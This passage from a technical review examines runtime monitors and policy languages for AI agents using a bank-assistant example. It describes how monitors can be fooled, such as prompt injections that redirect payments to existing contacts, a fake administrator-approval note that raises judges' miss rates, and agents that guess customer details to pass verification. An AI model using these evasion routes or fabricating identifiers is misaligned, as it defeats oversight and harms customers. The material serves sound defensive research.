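| Missed theft | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe script 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Safe script 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

It then looks for the simplest combination of predicates that is true of the theft and false of the safe scripts. The answer it finds is that the program reads credentials and contacts an outside host. AutoSpec adds this as a new branch, and the result is:

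```
(net_call and not is_pkg_mgr) or (reads_cred and ext_host)
```

A person can read this and decide whether it makes sense. They might notice that the exception would let through a malicious package, or that the new branch doesn't quite work as described. In the example, the program reads the credentials at one step and contacts the host at another, but AutoSpec's rules test one event at a time, so one of the predicates would have to look back at earlier steps.

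On code, the revised rules cut false alarms from 31 to 2 and missed no unsafe traces. On robots, they cut missed unsafe traces from 35 to 3 but raised 4 false alarms. Ma and colleagues say these results come from held-out traces, but the robot test contains all 52 unsafe robot traces in their dataset, so some of the test traces were probably also used to develop the rules.

A separate experiment better shows how the rules would do on new tasks. Ma and colleagues learned rules from 70% of the traces and tested them on the other 30%. The code rules caught 91.7% of the unsafe traces with no false alarms. The robot rules caught 88.9%, and 80% of their alarms were correct. These are still good results, although the robot test had only about 30 traces.

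AutoSpec can only combine predicates that somebody has already written, and each kind of agent had between 16 and 24 of them. If nobody had written `is_pkg_mgr`, AutoSpec couldn't have learned the exception.

It also depends on the labels. Ma and colleagues suggest collecting them from users' decisions to approve or reject tool calls. But most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. If AutoSpec labeled commands safe based on approvals like those, it would learn to allow that command.

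### Checking a compiled policy before it runs

NOMOS, the system from Yu and colleagues, starts from the written policy instead. It compiles the policy into a gate, a program that allows or blocks each tool call without consulting a model. There are four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It can only fill in "block when ...", using a fixed list of conditions that people have written. NOMOS runs this step five times and keeps the rules that a majority of the runs agree on.
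3. Ordinary code checks that each rule can work with the tools available, and repairs or rejects those that can't.
4. NOMOS writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

The third step is the unusual one. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers. No conversation could have got past identification. NOMOS has information about which tools can satisfy each condition, so it exempted those two from the rule.

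Other checks catch rules that require the customer's confirmation just to look up a flight, rules that refer to an argument the tool doesn't have, and rules that no available tool could satisfy. The checks don't need a theorem prover or an SMT solver because they only compare lists of tool names and arguments. But they examine each rule separately, so they don't catch two rules that block each other.

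These faults were common. NOMOS repaired or rejected 36.7% of the candidate airline rules and 13.2% of the retail ones. When Yu and colleagues compiled the policies with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked.

These tests used Gemma 4 26B, a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. A much larger model made some of the same mistakes, including an identification rule that would have refused every call in the airline tasks.

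Yu and colleagues then ran the compiled rules on τ²-bench and used separate, hand-written rules to count violations among the calls that changed data.

| Tasks | Violations without NOMOS | Violations with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% |

The airline agent also completed at least as many tasks with the compiled rules as with a hand-written set. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules, one of them about where refunds may go. A missing rule is easy to overlook because it causes no errors. The hand-written rules did not cover the whole policy either, so the true violation rates may be higher.

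### Rules that work but are wrong

A rule can pass all of these checks and still have the wrong meaning. In a test with a telecom company's policy, one clause required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS produced a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill *was* overdue, which is the only time the agent should request payment.

Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations in which an unguarded agent had completed its task and checking which calls the new rules would have refused. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, above the 90% at which NOMOS flags a rule for repair. The same condition, applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, would have refused none of 44 calls. The developer could therefore drop the condition from the payment tool and keep it on the phone line tool.

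Replay doesn't catch subtler mistakes. The airline policy forbids changing basic economy flights but allows passengers to upgrade their cabin. NOMOS blocked both, because the agent uses the same tool for each. The refusals were too rare to trigger a flag. The hand-written rules contained the same error, so comparing them with NOMOS's rules didn't reveal it. Yu and colleagues found it only by having a stronger model review the refused calls and then checking its answers against the records.

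A predicate can also be much weaker than its name suggests. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy that forbids any change the user didn't request. The predicate behind it treats a payment as requested if the user named the recipient or has paid them before. The compiled rules blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attack runs, the injection led the agent to pay one of the user's existing contacts instead, and the rules allowed it.

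Progent's task-specific policies avoid part of this problem by starting from the user's request. But the request may not name the recipient, for example when a user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file.

The bank could test Rule 4 by replaying the payments assistant's old conversations. If the rule blocks every email to an outside address after an account read, the replay would show that it blocks harmless messages to plumbers. But if the rule looks only for text copied from the account, it would block very little, and the replay wouldn't reveal that it is too loose. To find that mistake, the bank would need examples of leaks, labelled by someone who had noticed that "a little over two thousand" gives away the balance.

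## What happens to the task when a call is blocked?

A monitor can be right to block a call and still leave Dana's request unfinished. Suppose she asks for her balance, and the assistant proposes `read_account` without verifying her first. The monitor blocks the call, and the model has to respond. It might ask Dana for her name and postcode, verify her and then read the account, which is what the bank wants. It might give up, or propose the same call again. Or it might call `verify_user` with a made-up name and postcode, which would satisfy the rule if they matched a customer.

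The share of unsafe calls that a monitor blocks doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

### Counting tasks instead of calls

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, use a measure that does, the safe success rate:

SSR = (tasks completed correctly with no violation) / (all tasks)

The ordinary success rate, SR, counts every correctly completed task, and SR − SSR is the unsafe success rate. Kamath and colleagues call SSR "utility" in the Agent-C tests.

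In an invented example, a bank gives its assistant 100 tasks, and the assistant proposes one unsafe call in each. The monitor blocks 94 of these calls. In 90 of those tasks the assistant gives up or repeats steps without finishing, and in the other 4 it finds a permitted way to finish. It also finishes 5 of the 6 tasks in which the unsafe call gets through.

| | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
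| Unsafe calls blocked | 0 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Tasks completed | 80 | 9 |
| Tasks completed safely | 0 | 4 |

A monitor can block 94% of unsafe calls while the SSR is only 4%. The SSR was zero without the monitor, so a low SSR doesn't by itself show that blocking did any harm. The middle row shows the result that the bank might consider harmful.

The correct outcome of a task can also be a refusal. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and wanted a full refund. The reservation record showed that the booking was more than 24 hours old, which made the ticket ineligible. The agent tried to cancel the booking anyway, and the verifier rejected the call. The agent then explained the policy, held to it when the customer insisted, and handed the conversation to a human, and the run received full marks on the benchmark.

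### The verifier tax

The survey by Dantas and colleagues reports that the verifier in this study stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, yet the safe success rate stayed under 5% in most settings because the agents found other unsafe routes. The study's original results support the two numbers better than they support the survey's explanation.

Sah and colleagues ran τ-bench's airline and retail tasks with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared a plain agent with two versions that split each turn into planning, acting and verifying, with the same model in all three roles. The verifier's prompt included the domain's safety rules in one version and only general instructions in the other. The verifier returned rejected calls to the actor with a reason, and the actor could try up to three times per turn. After a third rejection, the last proposal ran anyway. This happened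 in only 28 runs. Each combination of task, model and agent version ran three times, for 2,970 runs in all.

This table compares the plain agent with the version whose verifier had the safety rules.

| Model and tasks | SR, no verifier | SSR, no verifier | SR, verifier | SSR, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
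| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success (SSR) was already close to zero without a verifier, so blocking can't be what made it low. It didn't fall with a verifier in any of the four rows. Dantas and colleagues list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", but these figures don't show a reduction.

There is also little evidence that blocks drove agents to other unsafe routes. The most common violation was using identifiers that the agent had not obtained properly, which an audit found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In the main example, a customer is reluctant to share personal details, and the agent looks up "John Doe" at postcode 12345 instead. But that agent had no verifier, so it wasn't reacting to a block.

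The verifier would probably have let the lookup through anyway, because under its printed prompt it must approve every tool that searches for a customer's ID. The 94% figure, which comes only from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, therefore probably covers only the violations the verifier checked for. It's also unclear whether the figure counts actions, as in the paper's abstract, or whole runs, as in its conclusion.

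The audit may also have been too strict. It counts any identifier "not grounded in retrieved environment state" as a violation. Taken literally, that would include an order number that the customer had typed into the chat. If the audit script worked that way, some of the successes it labeled unsafe were harmless.

Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" mainly to mean the extra computation. The versions with a verifier needed 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent. Some of that increase came from the planner.

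Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating and report that nobody has independently replicated the study. They cite two other benchmarks that show a gap between completing tasks and completing them safely. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks without violating any safety constraint, but the benchmark had no mechanism for blocking calls. In the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably.

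Dantas and colleagues also hypothesize that blocking might hurt performance because a model rarely sees refusals in training. On their account, a refusal puts the model in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more mistakes, and each mistake leads to another unfamiliar situation. In imitation learning theory, such errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Sah and colleagues' data suggest a much milder effect. Agents completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong, 18.7% when the only problem was a rejection, and 7.7% when a run had both a rejection and a tool error.

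### Why utility rose with Agent-C

Agent-C's tests also used τ-bench, but there enforcement raised utility for every model. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Verifier tax study | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| What checks each call | The same model that acts as the agent | An SMT solver |
| What the model receives after a refusal | The verifier's reason | Usually nothing until its tries run out |
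| What happens when the tries run out | The last proposal runs | The model gets an error message |
| Who plays the customer | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| What counts as a violation | Anything a separate audit flags | A breach of the policy that Agent-C enforces |

Better feedback can't explain Agent-C's advantage, since the agents in Sah and colleagues' study got more feedback. Model size can't explain it either. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model Kamath and colleagues tested, is smaller than both of Sah and colleagues' models, yet its retail utility rose from 11.3% to 42.1%.

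Backtracking, Agent-C's way of regenerating a call, explains part of the rise. Without it, Qwen3-8B's retail utility was 5.6 points lower, less than a fifth of the 31 points gained. The simulated customer may also matter, since a weak model in that role can derail a conversation that the agent is handling well, but neither team tested this.

The last row of the table probably matters most. Without a guard, Qwen3-8B broke a rule in about 77% of retail runs, so its utility could not have exceeded about 23%, however many tasks it finished. Agent-C removed that limit because its monitor enforces the same policy that is used for scoring. In Sah and colleagues' study, the verifier allowed invented identifiers that the audit penalised, so the limit did not change.

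Agent-C might have done worse under that audit. Its version of the bank's Rule 1 accepts any name and postcode as long as the lookup succeeds, so a model could satisfy the formula by guessing a real customer's details. Sah and colleagues propose a check that rejects identifiers that no earlier tool call returned. For `verify_user`, the bank would need a variant that looks for the name in Dana's own messages, but Agent-C's trace holds only tool calls.

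### When blocking helps the agent finish

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested a simpler monitor in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They wrote four short Python checks, called gates, for τ²-bench's airline tasks. Each gate reads the database before a tool changes anything, and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One gate rejects cancellations that the fare rules forbid.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the gates raised the share of tasks completed from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same result, a rise from 30.8% to 43.1%. The chance of succeeding five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, a newer model, the share of tasks completed rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test.

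The airline's tools carry out forbidden changes without returning an error. Once the agent has cancelled a ticket it shouldn't have, the final database is wrong and the task has failed, whatever the agent does next. 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with GPT-4o-mini were of this kind. If a gate blocks the call, the agent can still get the task right. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

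The retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, and gates added nothing there. On eight retail tasks, the completion rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, partly because of a bug in one of them.

The airline gates varied in quality. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and produced nearly all of the improvement. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, only 2 of them correctly. On one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five attempts.

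Reddy and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from the blocks and how much from the reasons that came with them.

### Telling the model what went wrong

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, tested the two separately. LeanGuard's policies are programs in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs. A policy has permits, requirements and forbids, and LeanGuard allows a call only if

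- at least one permit for it holds,
- every requirement that applies holds,
- no forbid that applies holds, and
- every check runs without an error.

The conditions can refer to the past, such as whether an event happened earlier or whether something has been true ever since. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program making these decisions matches a separate logical definition of what a policy means.

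The study tested five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from τ²-bench. One group of agents had no guard. In the second, the model learned only that a blocked call had not run. In the third, it also learned which rule the call had broken and received a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

| | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
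| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | – | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later done properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

When a refusal gave no reason, agents often tried again. One of the smaller models made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions. Giving a reason reduced these repeated attempts and helped agents recover more often. It also seems to have let agents complete about half of the tasks they had failed because of blocking, though that difference could be due to chance.

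The 9% recovery rate is less bad than it sounds because many of the refused actions should never have gone ahead. Some clearly violated the policy, and many others were attempts to use the customer's tools.

LeanGuard didn't raise task completion as the airline gates did, probably because there was less damage to prevent. Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of the 1,390 runs without a guard. Even if the agent had completed the task in all 28, the safe success rate without a guard would have been 70.7%, practically the same as the 70.9% with LeanGuard and reasons. Violations that changed no data, such as reading an account too early, don't lower this rate.

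On a second benchmark, which tests attacks, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had given the agents permission to read data but not to change it. Some of the attacks that still worked needed no forbidden call, such as getting a medical agent to give a wrong diagnosis in its reply.

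### Repairing the call

LeanGuard can also look for a corrected call without asking the model. Let x be the arguments of the refused call and C a finite list of possible edits. The search looks for an x′ in C such that

EditOK(x, x′) and the policy allows x′,

where EditOK is a test for whether the edit keeps the user's intent. Lean must also produce a proof that the policy allows the new call.

Suppose Dana has sent the plumber $300 today and the assistant proposes sending another $250. That would exceed the $500 limit, but a payment of $200 would be allowed. If Dana is paying a deposit, however, a partial payment may be worthless to her, and EditOK should reject the change to $200. The proof covers only the bank's policy, so protecting Dana's intent depends on how well someone wrote the EditOK test.

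Sankar and colleagues tried the search on the 1,613 calls that LeanGuard's policies had refused in the τ²-bench runs. Only 252 had failed because of a wrong argument. The others needed something an edit can't supply, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval. The search found a provably allowed edit for 88 of the 252, or 35%, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 cases, the edit changed a refund's destination to the original payment method.

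The agents never received these repairs, because the search ran after the conversations were over. In 22 cases the agent had later made the same correction itself, and it completed 16 of those tasks. It completed 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs were often right, but agents that find the correction may do better in general.

### Cleaning up after a failure

Sometimes no rule blocks the call, and the harm is done. AgentSpec can already run a set action when an agent breaks a rule. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, describe a language for the whole response to an incident, from noticing it to stopping it from happening again. An AIR rule for the bank might look like this, supposing that the assistant has a tool for requesting recalls:

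```
rule @paid_unapproved_recipient
trigger transfer
check
    money has gone to a recipient who is not
    on the approved list.
remediate
    request a recall of the transfer,
    then tell the customer what happened.
end
```

The rule applies after `transfer` has run. The agent's own model reads the check, which is in plain English, and uses its tools to find out whether the description fits. If it does, the model carries out the remedy and ends the original task. It then writes a new guardrail rule, also in English. In later tasks, AIR checks the agent's plans against this rule and blocks any that match. Very little of this is formal apart from the layout of the rules. A model that missed the problem when it made the transfer may miss it again when it reads the check.

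Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on code, household robot and web browsing tasks. They wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, and judged by hand whether each response had worked. Added up over all categories, their results are:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 | 535 (94%) |
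| Household robot | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Web browsing | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The perfect score for remedying code incidents excludes the 445 that Xiao and colleagues considered irreversible, such as deleting a file or posting it online. These made up almost four fifths of the code incidents, and for them AIR could only try to prevent a repeat. A bank transfer may be just as hard to reverse. The code agent took about seven seconds on average to detect an incident.

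These rates are also a poor measure of safe success. In a run with an incident, the agent has already broken a rule, and AIR ends the task after the remedy, so the run counts as a failure however good the cleanup is. SSR could improve only in later runs, if the new guardrail rule keeps the agent from repeating the mistake.

That depends on the new rule being neither too narrow nor too broad. In Xiao and colleagues' example, an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. AIR responds with a rule that blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders, including harmless plans. AIR wrongly flagged none of 85 safe robot and browsing tasks as incidents, but that test didn't count plans wrongly blocked by the new rules. After one bad transfer, the bank could end up with a rule against paying anyone new, so it should test each new rule on old conversations before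 switching it on.

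## What does each language guarantee?

Even if the bank has tested its four rules and everyone agrees that they are right, whether a monitor can enforce them depends on what kind of rules they are. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory for ordinary programs long before AI agents existed. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts that theory to agents whose actions can't be undone.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

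A safety property is a rule that can only be broken at some finite point in the trace, after which nothing can undo the violation. An agent that reads an account without first verifying its owner, for example, breaks Rule 1 at that call, whatever it does later. The trace up to and including that call is called a bad prefix. All four of the bank's rules are safety properties. Rule 3, for instance, is broken at the transfer that takes a recipient's total for the day above $500.

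"Every transfer is eventually followed by an audit notice" is not a safety property, because no finite trace can definitely break it. If the agent has sent $300 but no notice, it could still send the notice later.

In 2000, Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can't enforce the audit rule because it has to act on the trace so far, and the notice could always still come later. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can also hold actions back and reinsert them later. It could enforce the audit rule by holding the transfer until the program issued the notice, then releasing both, so a transfer without a notice would never go through.

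This rarely works for an agent that makes one tool call at a time. The agent waits for the result of the transfer before it chooses its next call, so holding the transfer would also hold up the notice. Ray therefore studies a gate, which has to allow, block or replace each call when the agent proposes it. A gate should be sound, so that it never lets the trace break the policy. It should also be transparent, so that it never interferes with a run that obeys the policy. Without transparency, a gate could enforce any of the bank's rules by blocking everything.

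Ray proves that if the predicates are always right, a gate can be both sound and transparent for exactly the safety properties it has enough memory to track. The gate follows the state of each rule as the trace grows and blocks any call that would complete a bad prefix.

The audit rule shows why the result covers only safety properties. If the agent is going to send $300 and then the notice, the run obeys the rule, so a transparent gate has to allow the transfer. If the agent is going to send $300 and never send the notice, the run looks identical to the first one when the agent proposes the transfer, so the gate allows it again and the rule is broken. Replacing the transfer with some other call doesn't help, because the gate would also replace it in the first run, which obeys the rule.

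Agent-C's `After` rules have this form, but its soundness theorem still covers them because it guarantees only that no session ends normally while a notice is outstanding. A gate can enforce this because it is a safety property, but it is weaker than what the bank wanted. The bank would do better to require the notice before the transfer. It could also change the `transfer` tool to hold each payment in a queue until the notice goes out, which restores the edit automaton's ability to delay an action.

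A rule that requires a notice within ten minutes is a safety property, because a monitor can detect the violation when the time runs out. But the monitor can't prevent the violation by blocking an action, because it can't stop time from passing. Ray cites earlier work that separates the events a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

### Why the daily limit is enforceable

Rule 3 looks harder than Rule 1, since the bank may have any number of recipients and has to remember an amount for each. Ray uses almost the same rule as an example and shows that a gate can enforce it. The gate keeps one running total for each combination of recipient and day. When the agent proposes to send an amount v to recipient k on day d, the gate checks whether

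spent(k, d) + v ≤ 500.

If so, it allows the transfer and adds v to the total. Otherwise it blocks the transfer and leaves the total alone.

The date has to come from a trusted clock. If the model supplied it, a hijacked model could transfer another $500 by giving tomorrow's date. The theorem also assumes that the gate has a record of every transfer that counts toward the limit, including those from earlier sessions.

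Ray also asks whether a program could check a policy for mistakes before anybody uses it, for instance by checking whether a rule can ever block anything. For some policy languages, no program can do this for every policy. If a language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, its policies can simulate any computer, so checking whether a rule can ever block anything is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever halt.

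Spending limits avoid this problem because their totals only go up. With a limit of $500 and payments in whole dollars, every total above $500 has the same consequences, so the checker needs to distinguish only 502 values (each total from $0 to $500, and anything higher). Recipients don't affect one another, so if the rule can fire, it can fire with a single recipient, and the checker needs to consider only one. The same method covers rules that require verification before account access or forbid the agent from sending anything after the user revokes its permission.

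This argument works for a limit per calendar day, where a new total starts at midnight. Ray's result does not cover the Dogwood rule for the past 24 hours, because payments more than 24 hours old have to drop out of the sum.

### When a predicate can be wrong

Rule 4 is a safety property too. A gate could enforce it perfectly if the bank had a predicate that always recognised account data, however the model phrased it. In practice, the bank would have to use a judge that makes mistakes.

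Suppose a model scores each email for how likely it is to reveal account data, and the monitor blocks every email above some threshold. A low threshold misses few leaks but blocks many harmless emails, and a high one does the reverse. Each rate of missed leaks has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, and these points form a curve that Ray calls the frontier. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that no method using the same information, even one that combines several judges, can do better than this curve.

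Ray measured this trade-off on 60 labelled tool calls, using four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 as judges. The thresholds came from a procedure that aims to keep missed violations below a target. The table shows results for the two middle sizes.

| Target for misses | 3B judge: missed | 3B judge: harmless calls blocked | 7B judge: missed | 7B judge: harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
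| 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 58% | 6.4% | 3% |
| 20% | 11.8% | 15% | 10.0% | 3% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 9% | 11.0% | 3% |

At a target miss rate of 10%, the larger judge blocks 3% of harmless calls, compared with 58% for the smaller judge. At a 5% target, both block everything, because the procedure needs at least 19 labelled violations to guarantee that rate and had fewer.

These calls were fairly easy to judge. Ray also gave 23 judges the task descriptions from AgentDojo, without the tool calls or anything before them. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations and blocked 78% of the harmless tasks.

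More information can improve the frontier if the judge can use it. Ray showed a judge each of 123 tool calls from AgentDojo twice, once with the instruction behind it coming from the user and once with the same instruction coming from a tool's output. The calls were identical, so a judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When shown the source, a 7B judge rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3B judge did so in 15 and gave both versions the same score in the rest.

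Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a judge misses each violation with probability β, independently of the others, the chance that it lets through at least one of H violations is

1 − (1 − β)^H.

With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of missing at least one of 100 violations is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This is roughly the situation with an attacker who makes 100 attempts. If instead the agent makes 100 calls, each with a 5% chance of being a violation, the chance of missing at least one violation falls to about 5%.

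In practice, misses are rarely independent. A judge that has blocked an email once will probably block the same email again, which helps the bank. But an attacker who finds a phrasing that gets past the judge can reuse it on every customer.

For an exact predicate, such as "the recipient is on the approved list", β is zero, so the total stays at zero however long the task is. This is the main advantage of such rules over rules that need judgement.

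Ray's procedure can also give a fallible judge a guarantee, but it needs a lot of labelled data. To keep the chance of any miss over 100 steps below 5%, the basic version aims for a miss rate of 0.05% per step, which takes at least 1,999 labelled violations. The guarantee is an average over many tasks. It also requires the violations in real use to resemble the labelled ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs different. When Ray added a 16-token note claiming an administrator's approval to the text the judges saw, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, with the threshold unchanged.

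### When blocking changes what the agent does

Running a monitor over old traces and counting what it would have blocked can give a badly wrong estimate of the monitor's effect, because once it blocks a call, the agent does something that isn't in the old trace.

Suppose two payments assistants each try to send $300 to an unapproved recipient, and their traces are identical when no monitor is running. When a monitor blocks the transfer, one assistant gives up and the other tries something else that is forbidden. The monitor will have to block the second assistant more often, and if the judge is fallible, each new attempt is another chance for it to miss a violation. Ray proves that the unblocked traces and the judge's scores are not enough to tell such a pair apart, so the developer has to run the agents with blocking switched on.

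Ray did this on AgentDojo, with a small 7B model as the agent and 949 runs for each setting.

| Judge | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7B | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3B | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The 3B judge stopped nearly all the attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The 7B judge disrupted the agent far less, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance.

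In a separate comparison of 389 cases, each run with and without a judge, the 7B judge prevented 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with it. For the 3B judge, the numbers were 34 and 5. Ray takes the new successes as proof that blocking changes the agent's later behaviour, though some may just be variation between runs. A test on recorded traces would have missed all of these successes, because a monitor can only remove attacks from a trace that already exists.

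This is a reason to give more weight to the live tests of Agent-C, Progent and FORGE than to results from recorded traces. Ma and colleagues' retest of AgentSpec's rules and Kekatos and colleagues' test of general approval rules measured whether a rule fired but could not measure what the agent would have done next.

### Assumptions that every language shares

A guarantee covers only the calls that reach the monitor. Progent can run as a proxy, which needs no changes to the agent's code. But Shi and colleagues note that the proxy can't protect tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools don't pass through it. Building Progent into the agent as a library protects these tools too, and takes a few lines of code.

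How much the monitor can observe also depends on what counts as a call. AgentSpec treats a Python program as a single action, while Quasar stops at every external call inside the program. But Quasar can also treat a function from an ordinary Python library as one external call, and then it can't observe what happens inside that function.

The predicates also have to be right, which is easy to overlook when a predicate sounds exact. "The user has been verified" may only mean that a name and postcode matched a customer, and the model may have guessed them. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems for verifying or monitoring agents and found that only Agent-C addressed the integrity of credentials, and only partially.

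Finally, the policy has to match its author's intent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes Progent's guarantees as heavily dependent on correct and complete hand-written policies. With Quasar, there may be no written policy, only what the user has in mind when the prompt appears.

### The five languages compared

The first table sets out what each language promises, assuming that it sees every call and that its policy is right.

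| Language | When it decides | What it guarantees | On what further condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Guardrails | After the model replies, before the runtime receives the reply | A reply that breaks a blocking rule never reaches the runtime | Any detectors in the rule are right | Harm that shows only in a tool's output; data passed between agents |
| AgentSpec | Before an action runs, after a state change, or at the end of the task | The fallback applies whenever all the rule's predicates are true | The Python predicates are right | What the user or model does when the fallback hands them the decision |
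| Quasar | Before each round of external calls | No external call runs until the user has approved it | Every effect on the world is in an external call | Whether the user should have approved |
| Progent | Before a call runs, and at each policy update | The set of allowed calls grows only with approval | Whoever approves expansions is careful | Harm through calls that the policy already allows; false statements to the user |
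| Agent-C | While the model writes a call or just after, before it runs | Every session that ends normally satisfies the policy | State queries are right, and no other process changes the data | Sessions that end in an error |

The second shows how fully each language can express the bank's rules. "Coarse" means the language can block every email to an unapproved address once the agent has read an account, whether or not the email contains account data.

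| Language | Rule 1: verify first | Rule 2: approval for new recipients | Rule 3: $500 a day | Rule 4: account data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Guardrails | Yes | Can block but not ask | Only a limit on each transfer | Coarse |
| AgentSpec | Yes, in Python | Yes | Yes, using the ledger | Coarse, in Python |
| Quasar | No | Asks about every transfer | No | No |
| Progent | Only through policy updates | Yes, with the list written into the rule | No | Only by blocking all email to unapproved addresses |
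| Agent-C | Yes | Yes, if something reliable records the approval | Yes, using the ledger | Coarse |

AgentSpec has no soundness theorem, and Kamath and colleagues describe monitors of its kind as best-effort. Yet it can express as much of the bank's policy as Agent-C can. Ray puts both languages in the same theoretical class, gates that enforce safety properties when their predicates are exact. If every AgentSpec rule used `stop` and every Python function were correct, no action that broke a rule would run.

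Agent-C and AgentSpec differ more in what happens after a violation. Agent-C checks every new attempt before it lets the call through. AgentSpec describes its monitor as re-evaluating until no rule is violated, but its formal definition doesn't include that step. In the definition, the agent runs the model's replacement action after self-examination without checking it again. A developer who relies on `llm_self_examine` should therefore test whether the software checks the replacement. Ray's theory allows a gate to replace a call only if the replacement is also safe.

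Quasar makes the most absolute guarantee in the first table, that Dana has agreed to everything, but it does worst in the second because it can't warn her that a payment would break the daily limit. This is less of a weakness than it seems, because Mell and colleagues designed Quasar as a base for other features. All of a program's effects are in external calls, so the bank could check its rules where Quasar collects those calls for approval. The translation from Python wouldn't undermine these checks, since Mell and colleagues report that the translated program makes exactly the same external calls as the original.

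Quasar is also the closest of the five to an edit automaton. Suppose a program pays the plumber and sends the audit team a notice that doesn't depend on the payment's result. Both calls are ready in the same round, so Dana sees the notice before the payment runs. She would spot a payment without a notice, or at least a rule could catch it. But if the notice has to include the payment's reference number, it isn't ready until the payment has gone through, so neither Dana nor a rule can check for it beforehand.

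Progent's conditions can't refer to earlier calls, but its policy updates let it approximate Rule 1. The task could begin with permission to call only `verify_user`. Once that tool had returned user 4471, an update could add permission to read account 4471. The solver would classify the update as an expansion, so somebody would have to approve it. The rule would therefore be only as reliable as that person's decisions and the updates the model writes.

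For Rule 4, Agent-C's theorem makes surprisingly little difference. The bank could forbid the sequence like this:

```
not Seq(read_account(user=u), True,
        send_email(to=r),
        r != "dana.reyes@mail.example"
        && r != "audit@bank.example")
```

Agent-C would always enforce this formula, so it would block Dana's message asking the plumber about Friday, just as Guardrails does. The theorem guarantees that the formula is enforced, but the formula is stricter than the rule the bank intended.

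AgentSpec and Agent-C can enforce Rule 3 because they can query the bank's ledger. Guardrails can't, because its `count` counts matches and doesn't add up amounts.

### How strong is the evidence?

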